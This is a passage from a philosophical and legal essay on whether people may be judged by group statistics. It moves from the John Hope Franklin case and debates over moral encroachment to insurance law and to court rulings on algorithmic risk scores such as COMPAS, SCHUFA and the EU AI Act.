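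With enough claims data, the insurer could avoid guessing her age. It knows which drivers live in Harbour and share her name, so it can use their claim rate directly and correct a model that is wrong about them. But there may be only a handful of such drivers. The insurer also can't tell from their claim rate whether the model is accurate for young drivers as a group. To check that, it needs either drivers' ages or methods designed for groups whose membership is estimated.

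## Does judging someone by group figures wrong them?

Judging someone by a group figure can seem unjust even when the figure is accurate and comes from a sensible reference class. Philosophers usually discuss this through the case of John Hope Franklin, the Black historian whom a woman at the Cosmos Club ordered to fetch her coat. Ayee (2015), in *ABC’s of John Hope Franklin*, dates the incident to the evening before Franklin received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 1995. He was hosting a dinner there for friends and had gone to the entrance to look for late guests. He politely told the woman that all the attendants wore uniforms and that one of them would be happy to help her.

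Tamar Gendler made the case well known among philosophers in 2011. She pointed out that the woman's guess matched the club's base rates, and concluded that in a society shaped by racism, good reasoning can lead people to beliefs they have moral reasons to avoid.

Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, gives figures for an imaginary club of the same kind, where guests and staff both wear tuxedos. On a busy night it has 500 guests, 5 of them Black, and 50 staff, all Black. Of the 55 Black people in the building, 50 are staff, so the probability that a Black man in the lobby is an attendant is about 91%.

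The woman's actual evidence was much weaker because the attendants wore uniforms. If one of Basu's 50 attendants is out of uniform, perhaps because his shift is over, then a Black person out of uniform is either that attendant or one of the five Black guests, and the probability that the person is an attendant falls to 1 in 6. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, adds that Franklin was 80 years old and would probably have been behaving like a host. The woman's guess was poor by any standard. If everyone had worn tuxedos, the same guess would have been a good one, and it would be less obvious what was wrong with it.

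### The belief and the order

One answer is that her belief was innocent, but she should still have waited for someone in uniform. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, test this answer with a case that keeps the belief but changes the conduct. Sally, a union organiser, visits an exclusive club where most people of her own marginalised ethnicity are staff. She mistakes Jim, a member and an eminent scholar, for an employee and introduces herself, hoping to unionise the workers. Sally has the same evidence and makes the same mistake as the woman in Franklin's case, yet it is far from clear that she has wronged Jim. Goodsell and Hawthorne conclude that Franklin suffered mainly from the presumptuous demand, and perhaps from the attitudes behind it.

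Basu thinks a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Her example in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* is Spencer, a waiter who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less than white diners on average. He predicts that a Black diner in his section will tip badly. Basu holds that Spencer wrongs this diner even if he serves him as well as any other, because people care what others believe about them as well as how others treat them. On her view, the wrong remains even if the diner does tip badly.

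Basu asks readers to grant that Spencer's belief seems racist and seems to wrong the diner, then argues that other explanations of the wrong fall short. A reader who sees no wrong until Spencer acts has little reason to accept her argument. An old objection is that people cannot be blamed for their beliefs because they don't choose them, but they can choose to suspend judgment. *Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* argues that the moral failure in such cases is the decision not to suspend judgment, and that a main reason to suspend it is to promote social equality. That reason also counts against judging people favourably by their group.

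### Moral encroachment

Basu and several other philosophers reject Gendler's conclusion that good reasoning and morality conflict here. They defend *moral encroachment*, the thesis that the evidence needed to justify a belief rises with the moral cost of being wrong. The idea has a familiar counterpart in matters of safety. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, a diner who merely dislikes nuts can take his word for it, but a diner with a deadly allergy cannot. Basu writes the general rule as a threshold. A person may believe a claim p on evidence E only if

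P(p | E) ≥ t

The evidence fixes the probability on the left. On the traditional view, moral considerations do not affect the threshold t. If moral encroachment is correct, the possibility of wronging Franklin raises t, so 91% may fall short of it. In that case, the woman in the club of tuxedos would be reasoning badly.

Defenders disagree about what raises the standard. Basu points to the history that produced the figures, and the real Cosmos Club had such a history. In *Desegregating the Cosmos Club*, Franklin (2010) recalls that the admissions committee turned down Carl Rowan, a distinguished Black journalist and diplomat, and that several members resigned in protest. In January 1962 the club declared that excluding anyone because of race was incompatible with its principles. Some of Franklin's friends put him forward to test the declaration, and that December he became the first Black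 member. The club insisted that it had never had a colour bar, and Franklin wondered aloud whether its failure to invite W. E. B. Du Bois and other eminent Black scholars had been an oversight.

The club's low share of Black members was therefore partly its own doing. Basu writes that facts may not be racist but "may be products of racism", and that people who rely on such facts owe more care to those they judge. She applies this even to Nathaniel, an imaginary visitor who silently counts the staff in Southern clubs and includes Franklin in his total. But Basu also says that we still resist such beliefs however high the threshold is. If no percentage is enough, the threshold is not part of the explanation, and she is defending a ban on inferring from race in such settings.

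Sarah Moss bases the higher standard on a duty to keep in mind that the person may be an exception. In her main example, a consultant visits an office where almost every female employee is an administrative assistant, sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is one too. The figure doesn't rule out that she is one of the few managers. According to Moss, once the consultant considers that possibility, as he should, the figure can't justify his belief. She extends this to weaker opinions, such as that the woman is *probably* an assistant. Moss calls this duty the rule of consideration and also uses it to support her theory of legal proof. Smartt (2020) rejects that theory in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* because it depends on the duty.

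### Risks that keep falling on the same people

Bolinger's version, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, ties the standard most closely to consequences. She asks when someone may *accept* a claim, meaning take it for granted and no longer allow for the chance that it is false. A person may do so if her evidence is strong in a sense other than probability, such as the sensitivity or normic support that philosophers use to explain why courts reject bare statistics. Otherwise, she may accept the claim only if being certain of it would not change what she should do.

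A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose the woman gains a benefit B by handing her ticket to a man who really is an attendant, and does a harm C by handing it to a guest. If the probability that he is an attendant is p, the order is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B, the value of the minute saved, is 1. If the insult to a guest counts as 5, she needs a probability above 5/6, or 83%, so Basu's 91% is enough. If it counts as 20, she needs more than 20/21, or about 95%, so she should wait for someone she can be sure of.

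Bolinger accepts that a single mistake of this kind might be trivial. But the woman is one of many people who treat dark skin as a sign of low status, and she can expect the others to go on doing so. If a Black professional attends 50 events a year and has a 2% chance of being taken for staff at each, he can expect it about once a year. A white colleague with a 0.1% chance can expect it once in 20 years. The Black professional also loses opportunities to show authority, and he may change how he dresses or where he goes to avoid the next mistake. Bolinger says that each person has a stronger reason not to join in because others make the mistake too, but does not say that each person's mistake therefore causes more harm.

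She explains part of the Blue Bus case in the same way. If courts relied on market shares, every unexplained accident would count against the company with the most buses, whereas eyewitnesses' mistakes would not fall so regularly on one party. Her account also allows some uses of group figures that Basu and Moss would find troubling. A guest who takes Franklin for a waiter may walk towards him to order a drink, if he knows that he will see whether Franklin has a staff nameplate before he speaks. If the guest is wrong, he has wasted a short walk but has not insulted anyone.

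In another of Bolinger's variations, Franklin wears a staff uniform to a Halloween party, and a guest asks him for her coat. She makes the same mistake, again by relying on a feature he shares with the staff. But he has much less reason to complain, because people choose what they wear and know what a uniform means.

### Letting evidence alone decide

Gardiner accepts that the woman behaved badly and that racial prejudice is common, but she denies that morality changes what evidence justifies. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, she says, you should believe only that it was *probably* yellow. Likewise, an office worker's sex would at most justify a belief about what is likely, and believing more than that is an ordinary error of reasoning. People also make many other errors, such as noticing race before more informative clues and exaggerating small differences in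 rates. Few people of any race commit robbery, for instance, so a higher rate among one group is almost no evidence about a particular member of it.

She also argues that moral encroachment has strange results. Suppose Spencer believes that his non-Black customers will tip above the restaurant's average, as the figures suggest, but refuses to believe that any of his customers will tip below it. His beliefs are inconsistent, because some customers must tip below average if others tip above it. Or suppose you see a man whose clothes and behaviour suggest that he belongs to a gang of drug dealers. You then learn that all the gang's members are Asian, as he is, and that few other people in the area are. This makes it more likely that he belongs to the gang, but on some versions of moral encroachment it makes your belief less justified, because the belief now rests partly on his race.

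Ignoring group figures can also hide injustice. Recognizing that a first-generation college student overcame unusual obstacles to become a professor requires knowing that people with her background seldom become professors. Gardiner would rather people held beliefs about individuals tentatively and gave them up readily. Two young men in a coffee shop once asked her how her homework was going. She did not mind the assumption, since most people there who looked like her probably were doing homework, but it bothered her that they asked several rounds of questions before accepting that she was writing a book chapter.

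Goodsell and Hawthorne press the objection with a fictional club that has always refused non-white members. Its racist owner has an unforeseeable change of heart and abolishes the rule, and Jacob joins that day as the first non-white member. Jerry, who knows about the old rule but not about the change, sees Jacob and concludes that he is staff. Jerry's premises are all reasonable, including the premise that a committed racist has not changed his mind overnight, and his conclusion follows from them. Anyone who calls the conclusion unjustified must explain how valid reasoning from reasonable premises led to it, while calling it justified but still a wrong to Jacob brings back Gendler's conflict.

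They also argue that moral encroachment would have to change people's degrees of confidence, and that such changes break the laws of probability. If a guest in Basu's club were cautious and gave each of the 55 Black people in the building only a 60% chance of being staff, she would expect 33 of them to be staff, although she knows that 50 are.

Bolinger can avoid this problem because her rule lets the guest remain 91% confident and only forbids treating the matter as settled. But the rule does not cover many everyday suspicions. In another of Goodsell and Hawthorne's examples, a woman grips her handbag more tightly when a stranger from a marginalised group approaches. She doesn't believe he will rob her, but slightly suspects he might.

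This disagreement does not affect the decision about the coat. A guest who is 91% confident and counts the insult as 20 will wait for a uniform, whether she thinks morality has changed what she may believe or only what she may do. The disagreement matters more for people like Spencer, who form an opinion and do nothing about it. *Moral encroachment* may also work in both directions. The objection in *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* is that high moral stakes seem to make belief in some racial generalisations easier to justify, the opposite of what the theory predicts for racial profiling.

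### Why statistics do not justify resentment

Some reactions to a person seem to need more than a high probability, even when race plays no part. In *Statistical resentment* (2021), David Enoch and Levi Spectre imagine that 95% of your co-workers badmouth each other. They argue that this figure never makes it appropriate to resent a particular colleague, but that a reliable friend's report that he badmouthed you can, even if the friend is right less than 95% of the time. Their point resembles Buchak's about blame for a stolen phone, and it helps explain why people hesitate to condemn Hank, the prisoner in the yard, on a figure of 99%.

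Enoch and Spectre looked for a single explanation that would also cover courtroom proof, lotteries and beliefs that wrong people. They found none, gave reasons to think none will be found, and settled for a "somewhat messier account". One difficulty is the claim that statistics alone *never* justify resentment. If every one of your co-workers badmouthed the others, you would not need a friend's report to resent your colleague. If 99.9% is not enough but 100% is, that sudden change needs a reason. Still, the contrast between statistics and a friend's report is hard to dismiss. It bears most directly on decisions that express blame, such as firing someone for misconduct. An insurer can raise a young driver's premium without resenting him, so an objection to his premium needs some other basis.

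### The right to be treated as an individual

People who object to such decisions often say they have a right to be treated as individuals, an idea that also influences laws on automated scoring. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, replied in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nobody could comply with this right taken literally, because it would forbid all generalising. All evidence depends on generalisations. A pilot's heart test predicts trouble only because earlier patients with similar results had trouble. A witness who reports seeing a blue bus is convincing only because people with good eyesight in good light are usually right.

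Schauer did not conclude that every accurate generalisation is acceptable. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* reports his view that people tend to overuse race and ethnicity because these traits are so visible. He also denied that avoiding ethnic profiling at airports generally leads to deaths. He thought it usually means that passengers must arrive 30 minutes earlier. This replaces a repeated burden on a few people with a small one on everyone, which is the better choice on Bolinger's account.

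The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a less demanding reading of the right. To treat someone as an individual is to use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. The woman at the Cosmos Club failed this test by ignoring Franklin's clothes. An insurer fails it by pricing a policy on age alone when the driver's record is on file. But race can also be relevant information. If it still helps Spencer predict tips after he has considered everything else he can find out, then he treats his customers *less* as individuals by ignoring it. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that using group figures is compatible with treating people as individuals, and explains the wrong of discrimination mainly by the harm it does.

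Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, gives more weight to people's ability to shape their own lives. On his account, treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how she has used her freedom, and not assuming that she cannot choose differently from others in her group. A 22-year-old with four years of careful driving has grounds to complain if her insurer looks only at her age. A doctor who uses a baby's ancestry to decide which inherited diseases to test for does not disrespect the baby in this way, because the baby has made no relevant choices.

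Eidelson's account explains why people accept group figures more readily in medicine than in policing. It is less helpful when a person has had no chance to show what she would do. An 18-year-old who has just passed her driving test has no record for the insurer to ignore, but she may still think it unfair to pay for other young people's accidents.

### Pensions and insurance premiums

Courts have relied on the idea of individual treatment most directly in disputes about sex and insurance. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to pay about 15% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average. In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay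 because of sex. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the generalisation about women was true, but pointed out that many women die earlier than the average man, and those women had paid more without getting a longer pension in return.

Suppose a pension pays $12,000 a year and lasts on average 20 years for men and 23 for women. Ignoring interest, it costs $240,000 for a man and $276,000 for a woman. The department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees, so a single price that covered everyone would be

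(10 × $240,000 + 2 × $276,000) / 12 = $246,000

Men would pay $6,000 more than their group costs, and women $30,000 less. Stevens did not think this subsidy made equal contributions unfair. In all insurance, people at lower risk subsidize those at higher risk, and nobody objects when people who look after their health help pay for those who don't.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented in part, argued that an employer can test whether a woman is strong enough for heavy work, but a pension fund can't find out how long she will live until it is too late to set her contributions. He saw nothing wrong with using reliable figures when no better information about the individual exists. By Lippert-Rasmussen's test he was right, provided the fund had used everything else it could reasonably learn. The majority noted, however, that men's heavier smoking might explain part of the difference in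 life expectancy. A fund that asked about sex but not smoking was ignoring something people choose, which is close to Eidelson's complaint.

The Supreme Court's rule goes further than either philosopher's account, because it forbids a fund to use a figure for women even if the fund has nothing better. It is also narrower than a right to be treated as an individual, because it covers only certain groups. A fund may not charge by sex or race, however accurate the figures are, but Title VII, the part of the Act the Court was applying, does not prohibit judging someone by the figures for her occupation.

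The European Court of Justice reached a similar result for a different reason. A 2004 directive prohibited insurers from using sex to set premiums and benefits, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged this provision, and in 2011 the court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The judges reasoned that the directive's aim was equal treatment, and that an exception without a time limit would let member states put off that aim indefinitely.

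Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, came closer to the reasoning in *Manhart*. She argued that sex is only a convenient stand-in for the habits and working conditions that affect how long people live or how well they drive, and that sex, like race, is beyond a person's control. After the ruling, the European Commission's guidelines allowed insurers to keep using engine size, although men tend to drive more powerful cars. Drivers choose their cars, and a large engine is a risk whatever the driver's sex.

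### When membership is only probable

The Los Angeles fund knew every employee's sex but not how long each one would live. An insurer that also doesn't know a customer's group may use the probability that she belongs to a given group. It is unclear whether a low probability makes the resulting treatment less wrong.

Suppose an insurer charges members of some group a $200 surcharge. It doesn't know which of its 1,000 customers are members, but each has a surname that indicates a 30% chance of membership. If it charges everyone 30% of the surcharge, each customer pays $60. The 300 members pay $140 less than they would if the insurer knew their group, and the other 700 customers pay $60 more. The insurer collects $60,000 either way. Uncertainty reduces each member's loss, but 1,000 people now pay because of the group's figures instead of 300.

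If the wrong lies in harm, as Lippert-Rasmussen holds, a smaller surcharge wrongs each person less. Bolinger's argument about patterns complicates this, because small surcharges can add up. If 20 companies use a customer's surname in the same way, she pays $1,200 in total and can do little about it short of changing her name. So having only a 30% chance of belonging to the group does not protect her much if every company sees the same clue.

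Accounts based on disrespect give less weight to the probability that the person belongs to the group. An insurer that ignores a customer's careful driving fails Eidelson's test whether it is 30% or 100% sure of her group. An insult can also be serious when the suspicion is weak. If a shop guard follows a man because he looks as though he *might* belong to a certain group, the man has much the same complaint as he would if the guard were sure. Someone who is uncertain can often ask. The woman at the Cosmos Club could have asked Franklin whether he worked there. That would still have been tactless, but he could have corrected her before she gave him an order.

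Suppose the woman had taken a dark-skinned Indian diplomat for a Black American, and therefore for an attendant. Whether she discriminated against him depends on the definition of discrimination. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden concludes that treatment is unfair in virtue of a trait only if the person's having that trait causes or explains it. The diplomat does not have the trait, so on a strict reading this view does not cover him. Hedden notes that for Eidelson it is enough that the woman *perceived* the trait and treated the diplomat worse because of it.

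Eidelson's version seems better. The diplomat received the same order as Franklin for the same reason, and it would be odd if the woman's mistake about his group excused her first mistake. He may lack one of Franklin's grounds for complaint, since Basu's argument depends on a history of excluding Black Americans from such places. Bolinger's argument depends on who is repeatedly exposed to the risk of being misjudged. If strangers regularly take the diplomat for a member of the group, he faces the same repeated mistakes as its members.

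European law protects some people from discrimination aimed at a group they don't belong to, even if nobody has mistaken them for members. In the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company put the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, saying that people there often tampered with them. Elsewhere it put them below two metres. Anelia Nikolova, who was not Roma, ran a shop in the district and could not read her meter. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that she could still complain of ethnic discrimination, since a measure aimed at an ethnic group can put others at the same disadvantage.

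## Do the courtroom objections apply to automated decisions?

Most people would not convict Hank merely because 99 of the 100 prisoners in the yard attacked the guard. Banks and public agencies rely on similar figures every day. Their algorithms give a person a *risk score*, which estimates the probability of some outcome in her case from how often it occurred among earlier people with similar records. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, argues that anyone who objects to convicting Hank on the statistic alone should also object to making a decision about a person on her risk score alone.

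### Holm's Merit Argument

Holm, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, is concerned with decisions that software makes with little or no human input. His argument has four premises:

1. Some property makes a person deserve a benefit, as being someone who will repay makes an applicant deserve a loan.
2. Whoever hands out the benefit must be justified in believing that this particular person has the property.
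3. Bare statistical evidence does not justify a belief about a particular person.
4. A risk score is bare statistical evidence.

It follows that nobody should hand out benefits on the strength of risk scores alone.

He applies this to three cases. A bank uses employment, credit history and demographic data to predict whether an applicant will default. A county receiving more and more reports of child mistreatment uses an algorithm to choose which ones to investigate. The algorithm gives Hannah's case 3 out of 10, because 3 in 10 children with records like hers suffer mistreatment, and nobody visits her. A country short of eye specialists uses software to check images of patients' retinas for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that causes blindness if untreated. Harry scores 2 out of 10, so his clinic tells him to come back in a year.

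Holm leaves open which property ought to count in each case and asks what follows once people have agreed on one. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a full-time job and uses a file of job records to identify the successful applicants. Before it pays out, the computer breaks and the file is lost, so the bank falls back on an algorithm that predicts who has a job. Holm points out that the applicants still deserve their loans because they have jobs, not because they probably have them.

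Holm takes the need for belief from Buchak, who argues that blaming Jake for the missing phone requires first settling whether he stole it. Holm thinks a bank or a clinic must likewise settle whether a person has the property that makes her deserving, and then decide what she should get because of it. He describes relying on a score as only "betting what the world is like". To explain why bare statistics cannot settle whether she has the property, he cites several theories that philosophers developed for courtroom cases, including sensitivity and normic support, but does not choose between them.

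### Does the decision-maker need a belief?

The broken computer example shows that having a job is what makes an applicant deserve the loan, but not what the bank should do when it cannot find out who has one. People are often right to act on the chance that something is true without believing it. A fire brigade, for example, answers an alarm even if most alarms turn out to be false.

Hannah's case is awkward for Holm. On his rule, the county should investigate if and only if it has a justified belief that she is being mistreated. A score of 3 out of 10 doesn't justify that belief, so the rule leaves her without a visit, as the algorithm did. Holm objects that the county has in effect found her "guilty" of not being maltreated. But if the county needs a justified belief before it leaves a child alone as well as before it visits her, it can do neither when it doesn't know whether she is being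 mistreated, which is what a visit is meant to find out.

The county needs a probability and a judgement of how bad each kind of mistake is. Of 1,000 children with Hannah's score, about 300 suffer mistreatment. Holm assumes that the cut-off minimises the number of errors, so the county visits none of these children and makes about 300 errors, because visiting them all would make about 700. But the two kinds of error are not equally bad. If missing a mistreated child is more than about 2.3 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, the county should visit all 1,000. The problem in Hannah's case was the cut-off, and a better one would still use her score.

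Some decisions depend on the probability itself. A driver's insurance premium pays for the risk of a crash, whether or not one happens. A bank can also charge higher interest for a higher risk of default.

Holm's premise is much more plausible when a benefit recognises something a person has done. Suppose a university cancelled its final exams and gave degrees to the students whom an algorithm expected to pass. A student denied a degree could fairly say that the university did not know how she would have done, even if the predictions were right 95% of the time. Dismissing an employee for theft because of a score would be worse.

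### Is every score bare statistical evidence?

Holm treats the three scores alike because each places a person in a group of similar cases. But the software judged Harry from an image of his own eye, and the disease, if he had it, could have changed that image. The score is therefore sensitive in the way a DNA match is, and it has the causal connection that Thomson asks for. A specialist who reads the image also relies on what happened to earlier patients whose retinas looked the same. If the specialist's opinion is individualised evidence, the software's score seems to be too.

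Hannah's score is closer to the yard figure. If the public records show only her parents' income and address, they would look the same whether or not anyone was hurting her. A credit file also contains information more directly connected to what the score predicts. Missed payments are the applicant's own doing, and the money troubles behind them may also cause her to default on the next loan. Her age and marital status have no such direct connection to default. How far the courtroom objection applies therefore depends on what goes into a score, and a lender can partly meet it by leaving out information like age and marital status.

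### The cost in wrong decisions

If a score is accurate, refusing to use it leads to more mistakes. Enoch and colleagues made this point about courts when they asked parents to choose a justice system for their children, and Holm accepts that it also applies to his cases.

Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10,000 diabetic patients have retinopathy and its specialists can examine only 2,000 people. Examining 2,000 patients chosen at random would find about 200 cases. If the 2,000 patients with the highest scores have an average risk of 40%, examining them would find 800. Refusing to use the scores would miss about 600 more people with a disease that can blind them.

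Holm replies that a legitimate decision, meaning one that the people affected should accept, needs more than accuracy. A decision about what someone deserves must also rest on the right kind of evidence. He thinks this explains why people who face an algorithm often complain that it does not treat them as individuals. But he finds it "hard to accept" that his argument would rule out the eye screening. He concludes that the argument gives a reason against relying on bare statistics, that other reasons can outweigh it, and that anyone who does rely on them should openly explain why the gain is worth it.

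This position is sensible, but much weaker than the one his argument seemed to establish. Holm doesn't say how much weight the reason should get, so it can't settle a close case. He is right to ask for an explanation, because the benefits of a score are easy to misdescribe. The eye software in his example is only as accurate as human experts. It helps by examining patients whom no expert has time to see, so a country with enough specialists would lose little by doing without it.

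### How a trial differs from an automated decision

A trial is usually about a past event, which may have left traces such as blood, footage and memories. A loan default that might happen next year hasn't left any. A lender can look for likely causes, such as a redundancy notice, but a rule that required evidence produced by the default itself would forbid all lending. This difference weakens the analogy with trials for loans and parole, but not for Hannah, because any mistreatment would be happening now and a case worker can go and look.

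A conviction also expresses blame, which most loan refusals do not. But some scores amount to accusations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe a tax authority that uses software to look for child benefit fraud. The authority places parents in categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence" based on details such as low income and dual nationality, then stops their benefits and demands repayment. The Commission notes the resemblance to a scandal over the Dutch tax office's treatment of families. Buchak's argument about Jake applies fully to these parents.

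An algorithm may decide millions of cases, so an agency can check its scores against what happened and count the mistakes, which no court can do for Hank's single case. The Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation found that the tool misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. If that rate held for a whole year, the tool would have misjudged 11,000 cases. Large numbers make such errors easier to detect, but they also mean that the same kind of person repeatedly suffers the same error, which was Bolinger's worry about group figures.

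Defendants can challenge the evidence against them. Hank could question an eyewitness's eyesight or produce an alibi, but he cannot refute the yard figure, because it is true even if he is innocent. Someone with a low credit score is in much the same position. She can correct a wrong entry in her file, but if everything in it is accurate, she cannot prove today that she will repay over the next five years. She also often doesn't know how each entry affects her score. In this respect, the automated decision is at least as troubling as the trial.

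Finally, a criminal court without good enough evidence acquits, because the law treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. The court can therefore exclude weak evidence and still reach a verdict. A clinic with 2,000 appointments has no such default. If it ignores the scores, it has to choose patients by lot, by order of arrival or by a doctor's hunch, and these methods may treat patients no more individually. This is the best reason not to apply the courtroom rule to Holm's clinic. The same reason doesn't cover punishments or fraud accusations, because an agency without good evidence can leave people alone.

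### Loomis and the secret score

Sentencing combines the two kinds of decision. Judges have to consider both the right punishment for the offence and the risk that the offender will commit another, as the Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017) notes.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had been the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His file included a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates offenders from 1 to 10, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the "risk assessment tools", and gave him six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because it was secret, rested on group data and took his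 sex into account.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld Loomis's sentence but limited the use of risk scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a COMPAS score must carry warnings, including one that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual".

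That warning doesn't help a judge much, since a hunch formed over years on the bench has the same limitation. Judges also had to be warned that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample and that nobody had yet checked its predictions in Wisconsin. This warning is more useful because it gives a judge a reason to doubt the score itself.

The court thought the secrecy acceptable because Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the entry recording 12 arrests. Neither he nor the judge could see how the company weighted the answers, and according to the defence's expert, the judge did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. Without the weights, a defendant can't tell which answers are worth disputing. The state's corrections department acknowledged that someone who is young, unemployed and has a record of failed supervision can score medium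 or high for violence without having committed a violent offence.

The limits also gave Loomis himself little help. The trial judge had mentioned the score when ruling out probation, but he later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. Any judge can make that claim after sentencing, and it is hard to check.

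Courts have not been consistent about group statistics in sentencing. A federal appeals court refused to allow a longer sentence for Shonubi based on the amounts 117 other smugglers carried. The Wisconsin judges allowed a score built from other people's records to count against Loomis, as long as it was not the deciding factor. They also accepted the use of sex because it makes the predictions more accurate, although accuracy had not been a sufficient defense for the Los Angeles pension fund in *Manhart*. However, the cases were decided under different laws, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

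### Ewert and tools that nobody had checked

Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. Prison staff used psychological tests and risk tools when they set his security level, considered him for parole and refused him escorted absences. He challenged five of these tools because their makers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

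Ewert's expert witness was Stephen Hart, the psychologist who had also criticised such tools for their margins of error. Hart testified that cultural differences probably affected the results, but he could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the claim because Ewert had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results.

The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert on this point in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. Ewert therefore didn't have to prove the tools wrong, only that the service had known about the concerns since 2000 and done nothing, though it could have studied them. To keep using the tools, the service has to research whether they work differently for Indigenous prisoners.

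The government's lawyers argued that "accurate" is the wrong word for a risk score, which only predicts well or badly. The majority replied that the prison service could then at least be expected to rely on scores that predict strongly. Two judges dissented because they read the law as covering only record-keeping, such as noting a test score correctly. The court unanimously rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he had not shown that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or that their results were unconnected to public safety.

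The Canadian judges did not address Holm's question. They did not object to judging a prisoner by what others have done, but they insisted on evidence that those others are a suitable reference class for him. This demand is more practical than Holm's because research can meet it. It also puts the burden on the prison service, which has the records, rather than on the prisoner. Such research is not simple, however. Hart noted that people vary in how strongly they identify with a cultural group and how far they adopt another culture, so the groups in any study will have unclear boundaries.

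The majority also pointed out that a badly fitting tool may keep a harmless prisoner in maximum security or rate a dangerous one as safe.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payments. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what the agency held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

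Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as the first case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that article. The judges noted that scoring assumes people will behave like others with comparable characteristics. They held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

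The judges mainly reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ, and the bank could not explain the method because it didn't know it. Treating the score as a decision closes this gap. Such scoring is now lawful only if a contract requires it, a statute with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the rights to have a person review the case and to contest the decision.

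The European ruling differs from the Wisconsin one mostly in who has to show what. The Wisconsin judges accepted the secrecy of COMPAS and trusted the sentencing judge not to give the score too much weight. The European judges looked at what the banks did with the scores, so having a clerk involved does not help a lender that nearly always follows the score.

Other rules restrict the inputs. German law forbids scores calculated solely from address data. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit requires lenders to judge applicants by their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and bars them from using social networks or sensitive data such as ethnic origin. These rules partly answer the courtroom objection, because a person's income and debts are better evidence of her own situation than her address is. But lenders can still judge her by how others with similar finances behave.

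### Predicting crime from a profile

The EU has come closest to turning the courtroom objection into a general rule, in Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act. The article prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. The European Commission's reason is that people should be judged for what they have done. It considers profiling to include applying the profile of a group, such as past gangsters, to a particular person. One example from its guidelines, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, is a police force that predicts crime from only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

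The prohibition does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The police may therefore use a system to assess a suspect against whom they have real evidence, much as most people would let the yard figure strengthen an eyewitness's testimony against Hank. The Commission wants these facts to be real, substantial and meaningful, so adding a trivial one does not avoid the ban. Permitted systems of this kind still count as high-risk under the Act and must meet requirements such as human oversight. A score like the one in Loomis's report, which a judge reads alongside the crime and the criminal record, would probably be permitted but high-risk.

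The article also does not cover predictions about places. The police may forecast which parts of a city will see the most crime, provided they do not profile individuals. Someone who lives in one of those districts may meet more patrols because of the district's figures, even though no one has calculated a score for him. The ban does not apply to predictions of administrative offences or to systems used only for national security either.

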